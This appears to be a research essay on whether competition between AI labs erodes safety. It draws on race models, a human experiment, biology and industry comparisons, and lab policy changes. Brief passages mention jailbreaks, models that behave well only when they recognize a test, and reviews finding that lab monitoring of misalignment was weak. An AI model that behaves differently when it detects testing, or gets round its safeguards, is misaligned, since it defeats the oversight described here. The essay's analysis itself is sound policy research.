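In this example, restraint becomes impossible when the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 years, and possible again when it falls below about 7 months. This happens only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. That range is narrow and would shift if the example used other values, so the result is better evidence that monitoring can backfire than that it usually does.

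A rational rival may still seem untrustworthy if it judges the risk differently. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the true risk. If one firm in the earlier example instead thought the risk was half as great as the other did, it would carry on for another year after seeing its rival stop at 2.3 years. If the more worried firm were right, the chance of collapse during that year alone would be 51 percent. A developer that is thinking of stopping therefore needs to know how dangerous its rival thinks the technology is, even if it can see everything the rival does.

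### Why the older result points the other way

Two evenly matched teams with public information are certain to cause a disaster in the 2013 model, but in *Racing to Ruin*, evenly matched firms stop when they can see each other's progress. The results differ mainly because the 2013 teams, like the states studied by Emery-Xu and colleagues, choose only once and cannot react to each other. In the newer model, one firm's decision to stop changes what its rival wants to do next.

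The 2013 race also has only one winner, whereas both firms in *Racing to Ruin* keep earning profits after they stop. If the next step could end the competition for good, a firm might take it before its rival could respond, so seeing each other's progress would presumably help less.

The newer result also depends on firms stopping permanently. Fudenberg and Koh note that the proof no longer works if firms can resume. Threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the old stopping point, or support an earlier and safer stop by deterring cheating. A real lab that pauses can usually restart, so permanent stopping is probably the model's least realistic assumption.

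### When labs publish every finding

Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes each discovery that makes AI more capable. All the labs then know their rivals' methods and reach each stage together, so working faster no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When three labs keep their findings private, each counts only a third of the danger it adds but gets the whole benefit of arriving a month earlier. When they share findings, the same extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third of a month, so the lab gets a third of the benefit. It therefore weighs danger against benefit as the industry would if it acted together.

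With full publication, the labs in Gan's main example would cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to an average of 0.06 percent, the same as under a common rule. A lottery for the prize would leave them at 0.33 percent. The effect of publication is surprising, since it is usually associated with faster progress. It happens because the labs care only about the prize, the value of their existing business, when they receive each, and the chance of losing everything, so none of them gains from research that helps its rivals just as much.

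Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short:

- Delays bring back part of the contest. In Gan's model, a three-month head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 25 percent.
- Labs can keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign developers can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out. Limiting publication to domestic labs would mean finding a way to keep foreigners from reading it.

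Published findings may also reach people who want to misuse them, so full publication conflicts with the security argument for keeping dangerous AI in few hands. The result applies only to findings about capability. A rule that let outsiders monitor how much computing power each lab uses for safety would not make any findings public, so it would remove neither the contest nor the externality.

### What labs could see in 2026

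Any lab can test a rival's released products, but it can't test the models that the rival uses only internally. Some evidence about these internal models comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used AI and how fast they were progressing.

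According to a secondhand summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR found that none of the internal models it examined in February and March was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19. A model that matched the best public models in May could have been ahead of them two months earlier, so this finding is compatible with a gap of a few months between internal and public models.

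Labs' own reports do little to fill the gap. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and concludes that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Governments may not know much more. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed, and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

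Information about the leading labs' capabilities is therefore somewhere between private and public. Whether the labs should reveal more depends on how close their capabilities are and how decisive a small lead would be, and nobody has measured the second factor for AI. If labs are mostly scaling up similar methods, a small lead may be decisive enough for disclosure to increase the danger. Disclosure is more likely to help if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has found yet.

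A rival's restraint is harder to observe than its capability. Releases are an unreliable sign of restraint, because a lab may keep training models without releasing them, or keep releasing models after it has stopped training stronger ones. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that news of a stop is late but always accurate, whereas a real lab could announce a pause and continue in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

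Outside checks could help with this, though the current ones are infrequent and voluntary. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026, and METR separately assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic that October. If exercises like these were the only way to detect a stop, a lab that stopped in late March would have waited until at least August for confirmation. In the first exercise, companies could also withhold information or leave without public notice, so rivals could not infer anything from a company's silence.

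In Gan's ideal case, developers publish their methods immediately, and real developers are far from doing that. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about 8 to 10 months on tests with private data and 4 to 6 months on public tests. In Gan's model, a lead of 8 to 10 months roughly doubles a lab's odds against a rival, which would leave much of the contest in place. Downloading a model also doesn't necessarily reveal how its developer trained it.

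Labs disclose little about how dangerous they think their systems are. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored 32 percent for transparency about risks and shared less about risks than about capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only 3 of 12 companies committed to publishing risk assessments on an ongoing basis. This lack of disclosure makes it harder for a worried lab to judge whether its rivals would stop if it did.

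An outside inspector could let labs share only some of this knowledge. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies in its report, so it could publish evidence about danger without revealing which company was ahead. An inspector with reliable access could confirm that a lab had stopped training stronger models while keeping its capabilities and methods secret. The lab's rivals would then have a reason to stop without learning that they were close enough to win.

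## Do people cut safety when they race, in experiments and in other fields?

The results so far come from models whose players calculate their best move. Real people may be more or less careful than these players. The most direct evidence comes from an online experiment and a study of structural biologists. In some industries, by contrast, firms compete hard without giving up on safety.

### An AI race for two pounds

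*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turned the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues into a game for real people. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other participant for "technological supremacy."

In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then see what the other did. A safe choice moves a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more right away, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If the players tie, they split the prize.

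As in the original model, a setback wipes out only the unsafe player's own earnings, and its probability rises in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe, up to a fixed maximum. Here, though, only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20 percent chance of losing all their earnings.

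The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in units, from a nine-round race in each version.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player is unsafe once, and the rival is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single unsafe choice is enough to beat a safe rival, and it adds little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. But if both players keep trying to stay ahead, they end up far worse off in the two riskier versions. They lose nothing by both being unsafe in the 10 percent version, so only the two riskier versions contain a dilemma.

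### What made players less careful

After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option about 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. A winner who chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time had about a 34 percent chance of losing everything when the maximum risk was 60 percent, and about a 50 percent chance when it was 90 percent.

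The drop from 64 to 56 percent is modest, and its cause is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and more than two thirds of its players were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 percent version.

Participants' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

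The rival's last move mattered most. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The estimate varies with the method. The ratio is 1.9 among players who had just chosen safe themselves, and it falls to 1.3, narrowly missing statistical significance, in an analysis that allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. That analysis may remove part of the rival's real effect, because the experiment matched strangers at random, so any similarity between partners probably came in part from their reacting to each other.

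The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to take more risk. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. Averaged over all situations, position made no clear difference.

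The findings about rivals and position came from unplanned, exploratory analyses, and most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. More fundamentally, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how careful the same people would have been alone, and the case for a single project depends on that comparison. Unsafe development paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival did, so even someone with no interest in winning had a small reason to choose it. Earlier experiments on contests suggest that competition itself can matter. According to the paper's review of them, people often take more risk when the winner takes most of the reward or when their own chance of winning is low.

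These choices differ from an AI lab's in several ways. Gambling with £2 is easier than gambling with a company, although the lab's prize is also much larger. Participants decided alone and within minutes, whereas a lab has safety staff, lawyers and a board who can object. A participant's setback also harmed nobody else. A shared disaster might make people more careful, because they would feel responsible for others, or less careful, because they would bear only part of the loss. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that a larger private penalty will always restore caution.

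### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a team that included both researchers from the human experiment had language models play the same game. Each of seven models controlled 60 players in two-company races. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent.

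GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but similar averages can come from different behavior. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both of which began with a safe move by each player.

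Some models also responded far more strongly to the stated risk than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose the unsafe option every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose it at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers described the company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had barely predicted their choices.

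The study also includes races among three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 16, 27 and 22 percent of cases, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rises steadily with the number of companies, but these results are a poor test of the theories about the number of competitors because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

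It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers told it the consequences of each choice, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people in studies of racing, and they are weak evidence of how human executives would behave.

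### Scientists who race to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, whose careers depended on the outcome of their races. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. Before publishing, a team uploads its result to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive is unusually useful for studying haste because it records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. It also has objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the data are and how well the proposed shape fits them.

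Scientists hurry because of the competition they expect, which no archive records. Hill and Stein estimated it indirectly by predicting how often other researchers would cite a result, using facts a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers already discuss it. As they expected, proteins with more predicted citations attracted more teams. Structures near the top of the range were about 60 percent more likely than those near the bottom to have two teams working on them at once, although even near the top only about one in ten structures involved such a late-stage race.

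Scientists spent about two and a half months less on the most promising protein structures than on the least promising ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The most promising structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

The gap in quality shrank by only a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, a strong predictor of quality, so the difficulty of studying important proteins probably doesn't explain most of it. Careless scientists choosing famous proteins wouldn't fully explain it either, because the same lead scientist's work was about half a standard deviation worse on promising proteins than on others.

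### Scientists outside the race

The strongest evidence comes from a comparison with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have much less reason to care about being first. Only 19 percent of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 percent from other labs.

The table uses Hill and Stein's estimates to compare how each group treated promising and unpromising proteins.

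| | Extra time spent on promising proteins | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| University and company labs | −2.5 months | −0.65 standard deviations |
| Structural-genomics groups | +1.8 months | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Gap between the groups | 4.3 months | 0.39 standard deviations |

The labs that were racing had a much steeper drop in quality on promising proteins than the structural-genomics groups did. If promising proteins were simply harder, the drop should have been the same in both. The structural-genomics groups did do somewhat worse on them, perhaps because those proteins were harder or because the scientists still cared a little about publication. On unpromising proteins, where there was little competition, the two groups' work was about equally good, so it is hard to argue that the structural-genomics scientists were just more skilled or better equipped.

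Nobody assigned scientists to these groups at random, and the structural-genomics groups tended to study smaller and less famous proteins, so Hill and Stein added an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a rival team was almost certainly working on it. Those scientists expected to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 for scientists who thought they had no rival. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with a drop of 3.4 percent overall and of 5 to 10 percent for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. Researchers in most of the other fields that Hill and Stein surveyed gave similar answers. The answers are about an imaginary project, but they are consistent with the evidence from the archive.

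The prize in these races is fairly small. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Scientists rushed anyway, which supports the conclusion that a race can occur without either offense dominance or a prize that leaves the loser with nothing.

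The comparison is evidence for weakening the competition for the prize, whether or not the number of competitors changes, because structural-genomics groups differed from ordinary labs mainly in what they were trying to achieve. It doesn't show that merging labs makes them careful, since these groups were separate organizations in several countries.

Haste in structural biology is also a milder problem than haste in AI. Later teams often study the same protein again, and Hill and Stein find that their improved versions close about three quarters of the gap in quality. Improving a structure is expensive because it usually requires a new experiment, and they estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. But a low-quality structure can stay in the archive until someone improves it, whereas a lab that releases a dangerous AI might have no second chance. Scientists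 who knew that a mistake would be permanent, and might kill them, would presumably give up less quality for speed. The study is therefore good evidence that competition creates pressure to rush, but the size of the effect may not carry over to AI.

### Why drug companies still run trials

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they rarely compete by skipping safety tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes this to approval before sale, legal liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines. It offers no data to separate their effects, and the same companies face all three at once. Cases where one of these safeguards was missing or failed give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

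Requiring approval before sale acts most directly on the race. If neither Lab A nor Lab B could launch without passing its tests, even a company that cares only about winning would gain no lead by skipping them.

Requiring approval for drugs doesn't stop companies from racing to complete their trials, and they can make mistakes along the way. Hill and Stein mention that AstraZeneca accidentally gave some people half doses in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, probably because of extreme time pressure. The error made scientists less confident in the results. Approval also depends on how well the regulator understands the danger. Grey and Segerie recount that the maker of OxyContin, an approved painkiller, kept marketing it aggressively after learning how addictive it was.

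Liability alone seems weaker. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for a regulator's approval. Grey and Segerie describe how Ford learned that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept producing the car. A company may therefore accept causing harm even when it expects to pay damages. Participants in the online race likewise kept choosing unsafe development, although they alone would bear the loss from a setback. The threat of a lawsuit deters even less when the possible disaster is large enough, because no company could pay the damages and the courts might not survive to award them.

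Commercial aircraft need strict approval, and their buyers are experts. Airlines employ engineers and pilots who can judge an aircraft, and they lose passengers and planes if it crashes. Even so, Boeing's 737 MAX, developed under pressure from a competing Airbus model, crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators had certified the plane, but the US authority had delegated much of the work to Boeing's employees, and approval gives less protection when the company in the race also does the checking.

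AI labs have few of these safeguards. Grey and Segerie note that most AI products need little or no approval, that liability law is underdeveloped, and that customers struggle to evaluate safety. Better information could help customers avoid a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It would do less to protect people who never bought the AI but are endangered by it, since buyers have little reason to pay extra for other people's safety.

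An approval system for AI would also have to differ from the one for drugs. A new drug is mostly harmless while it sits in the laboratory, so a regulator can wait until the company wants to sell it. A powerful AI could cause a disaster while its developer is training it or using it internally, so approval before sale could come too late. Regulators would also need tests that reliably reveal the danger. They can count how many patients in a drug trial recover or fall ill, but an AI may behave well in a test and differently afterward. A country can also keep an unapproved foreign drug out of its pharmacies, but its approval rules would not protect it from an AI disaster that began in a lab abroad.

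## Have AI labs cut safety because of competition?

Hill and Stein had a comparison group of scientists with little reason to race. There is no such group in frontier AI because every leading lab has rivals, so nobody knows how carefully any of them would work alone. The evidence is the changes labs have made to their tests, policies and reports, and the reasons that they and others give for those changes. The evidence linking competition to weaker promises and greater secrecy is stronger than the evidence linking it to weaker safety work.

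### What would count as evidence

A convincing case needs a safety step that a lab shortened, dropped or weakened, and a reason to think the lab did so because of a rival. An internal message canceling the last two weeks of tests because another company was about to launch would be evidence of both. Public cases rarely include evidence this direct.

Labs also relax safety rules for reasons unrelated to competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a history of earlier versions. In October 2024 Anthropic began allowing six months' worth of improvements to a model, instead of three, before it had to repeat its full risk assessment. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, partly because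 few employees could steal a model. Both changes made the policy easier to meet, and Anthropic did not mention rivals in explaining either one.

A lab's stated reasons for cutting safety can mislead in either direction. A lab that hurried to beat a rival may not want to admit it, and one that wanted to save money may blame its rivals because that sounds better. Even insiders may not know what happened. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised."

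Testing times are especially hard to interpret because automated tests run faster than human ones. Suppose a lab cuts its testing time from 180 days to 7. If better tools would have let a lab with no rivals do the same work in 60 days, automation explains 120 of the 173 days saved, and competition could explain at most the other 53. Nobody outside a lab knows how long its tests would have taken without rivals. That time also differs between models, since a small update to a familiar system needs fewer new tests than a new kind of system.

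A lab without rivals would want to launch early too. Even in Gan's model, a lone developer loses a little by waiting. A real one would also have investors to satisfy and expensive chips to pay for. So some of the haste people attribute to racing would remain if the race ended.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the *Financial Times* cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Both accounts repeat the *Financial Times* story, so all three count as one piece of evidence.

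To fit six months of testing into one week, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast, which automation might make possible for some tests. The Decoder reported that OpenAI set out plans in the same month for automated tests that could keep up with frequent model updates, supplemented by in-depth reviews. But automation alone would not make tests less thorough, so the claim that tests had become less thorough is more worrying than the shorter testing time.

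Competition is a plausible cause of the cut in testing time, given how the scientists in Hill and Stein's study behaved, but the public evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of automation or an ordinary wish to start earning money. City AM describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) places the cut in the same context. Neither account identifies a test that OpenAI dropped because of a particular launch. When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

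### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The updated framework does mention rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires before a launch. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI would

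- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause has a rationale besides helping OpenAI compete. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm than they used to. This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control, because each model that its developer can't control adds another danger, however many such models already exist.

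The conditions also limit how far a race to the bottom could go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that rate 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 5 but not to 2, assuming that "more protective" means more protective than the rival's. If every lab had the same clause and kept to it, none could use it until some lab had released a model with weaker safeguards for another reason. The clause could then spread that cut in safety to other labs.

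The permission to make adjustments could cut safety only if OpenAI used it. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, which would at least make one easier to recognize than a shortened test. The same revision also narrowed the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that it no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change could reflect a different view of the danger as easily as pressure from competitors.

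OpenAI has since added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, and expects to keep changing it. Where a law covers a safeguard, a lab has less freedom to lower it in response to competition, because the legal requirement doesn't depend on what rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that voluntary frameworks like OpenAI's became a foundation for such laws.

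### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab weakening a commitment and giving competition as a reason. The first version of its policy, from 2023, divided capabilities into levels and matched each level to a set of safeguards. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied regardless of what other labs did.

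In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a third version, which dropped this unconditional promise. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost quoted a company statement to *Business Insider* that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic kept the change in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, and explains it as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

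That admission makes the case harder to classify. Anthropic weakened a promise because it expected competition to make keeping it too harmful to the company, not because a rival had just overtaken it during a pause. Anthropic had also come to find fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, which was a reason for the rewrite unrelated to rivals. Still, the company says other developers' actions drove the central change, which is much stronger evidence than a reporter's description of a tight race.

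### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The current policy contains two commitments to delay that depend on competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as long as necessary, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A third commitment, to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when it is no more expensive, may not involve any delay.

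The first commitment resembles the leader's behavior in the 2013 model with public information, where the leading team takes as much care as its margin allows. Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This is the most dangerous case in the models and the one where waiting would most endanger a lab's position. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it does not promise one.

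The distinction began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or will double, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

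At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, search them with AI for signs of trouble, and test its models' behavior more systematically. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, and include making a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access, up to the company's chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. The difference between its plans and its recommendations therefore roughly shows which safety measures it thinks depend on rivals or regulators, although nobody has estimated their cost.

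In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. If they are right, the damage extends beyond Anthropic, because a broken promise gives rivals a reason to trust less, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms stop only if they trust each other enough.

The policy does create a way to detect future cases. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its models' risks with those of other labs' models, and judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must explain in its public risk report how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. Such a decision would be close to direct evidence that competition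 had lowered a lab's standards.

### Secrecy and late reviews

Competition has also affected what labs tell the public about safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers."

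Here the lab cites its rivals as the reason for secrecy. The motive need not be selfish, since a lab that considers its competitors careless may want to slow them down for everyone's sake. Either way, outsiders have to trust conclusions they can't check. Secrecy also keeps labs competing for the prize, as in Gan's model.

Anthropic did let METR see the evidence, which a lab that cared only about winning might not have done. Competition weakened publication as a safety step, but not the assessment itself.

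Late publication is another possible sign of haste. If a lab releases a model before outsiders can read about its dangers, criticism comes too late to affect the launch. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, but its broader risk reports appear only every three to six months. Its August 2026 report covered the models it had in mid-July. METR published reviews of two sections of that report on October 20 and November 5, 97 and 113 days after July 15.

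METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

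None of this delay is clearly linked to a rival. Progress is measured only after the research that produces it, and careful outside reviews take time. A lone developer that published risk reports on the same schedule would have the same problem. Competition makes the lag matter more, though, because labs keep building while reviewers are still studying older models.

### Safety work that labs have kept or expanded

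Anthropic has expanded some optional safety projects, which suggests that competition has not had a large effect on every kind of safety work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal with an automated system on October 6, 2026, 87 days ahead of schedule.

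The result also matters for the reports about OpenAI, because an automated search that matches hundreds of outside testers could shorten testing without making it less effective. But the search for jailbreaks is unusually easy to automate, because a computer can try many prompts and check whether the safeguard holds. It is harder to automate a search for dangers nobody has thought of, or for a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

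Labs also accept more outside scrutiny than they have to. In early 2026, four of them joined an assessment METR designed to study the risk that AI agents might operate outside their developers' control. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, which Felstead cites as a form of cooperation. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

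Most of the safety work that labs have expanded takes little time away from development. A lab can run an automated search alongside training, and an outside evaluator can study a model without stopping work on the next one. The promise that Anthropic weakened, however, could have forced it to stop. Competition may therefore affect a lab's willingness to wait for the results of safety research more than the amount of research it does. The November pause is a partial exception, though it applied to releases and came from a company that says it can't pause for long alone.

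Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same pattern in the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On his reading, the company would accept embedded evaluators even if no other lab did, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. Companies have legal reasons to describe such threats fully to investors, so the warning may overstate how Anthropic's managers see their situation, but it still gives future shareholders reason to expect fast development.

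### Customers and reputation

Felstead allows that profit can also motivate safety if the market demands it. Corporate customers don't want a model that leaks their data or helps someone attack their systems, and a lab with a reputation for accidents may lose them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a misuse-detection system that the company designed with more than 100 customers in industries such as banking, health care and law.

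The same project also shows how customers' demands can work against safety. Many customers want Anthropic to keep none of their data, but Anthropic says some misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The new system stores the data on computers that the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use two of Anthropic's advanced models with no data retention, which presumably makes some misuse harder to notice. Anthropic didn't attribute this arrangement to competition, but customers who dislike monitoring could threaten to switch to a rival.

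Buyers have little reason to pay for other people's safety, so commercial pressure is more likely to produce reliable products than protection against a shared disaster.

### Labs under similar pressure

Labs that compete for the same customers make different choices about safety. A few have committed to publishing regular risk assessments, while most have not. If competition determined how much a lab could do for safety, the others should have driven those few out of the market or forced them to drop the commitment. Leaders' values, company structure and customers evidently give labs some room to choose.

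OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also respond to rivals differently, and market conditions alone don't determine either approach. OpenAI's clause permits it to relax its own requirements when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors are careful.

Differences like these don't show how large the effect of competition is. Suppose that, without rivals, Lab A would spend 30 percent of its research budget on safety and Lab B would spend 10 percent. If competition halves both shares, to 15 and 5 percent, Lab A's share is still three times Lab B's, so comparing the two labs would not reveal the cuts.

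Labs may also face unequal pressure, since a company with a comfortable lead or a profitable search engine can survive a delay that might ruin a start-up. Another weakness of rating labs on their published policies is that a careful lab that publishes little can score worse than a careless one with an impressive framework. The safest conclusion is that competition does not force every lab to the same level of safety. How much each lab would do without competition remains an open question.

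### Safety that depends on limited capabilities

Competition could have seriously weakened safety without a catastrophe having happened yet, because today's models may be unable to cause one even when their safeguards are poor. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that misalignment in its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

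They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

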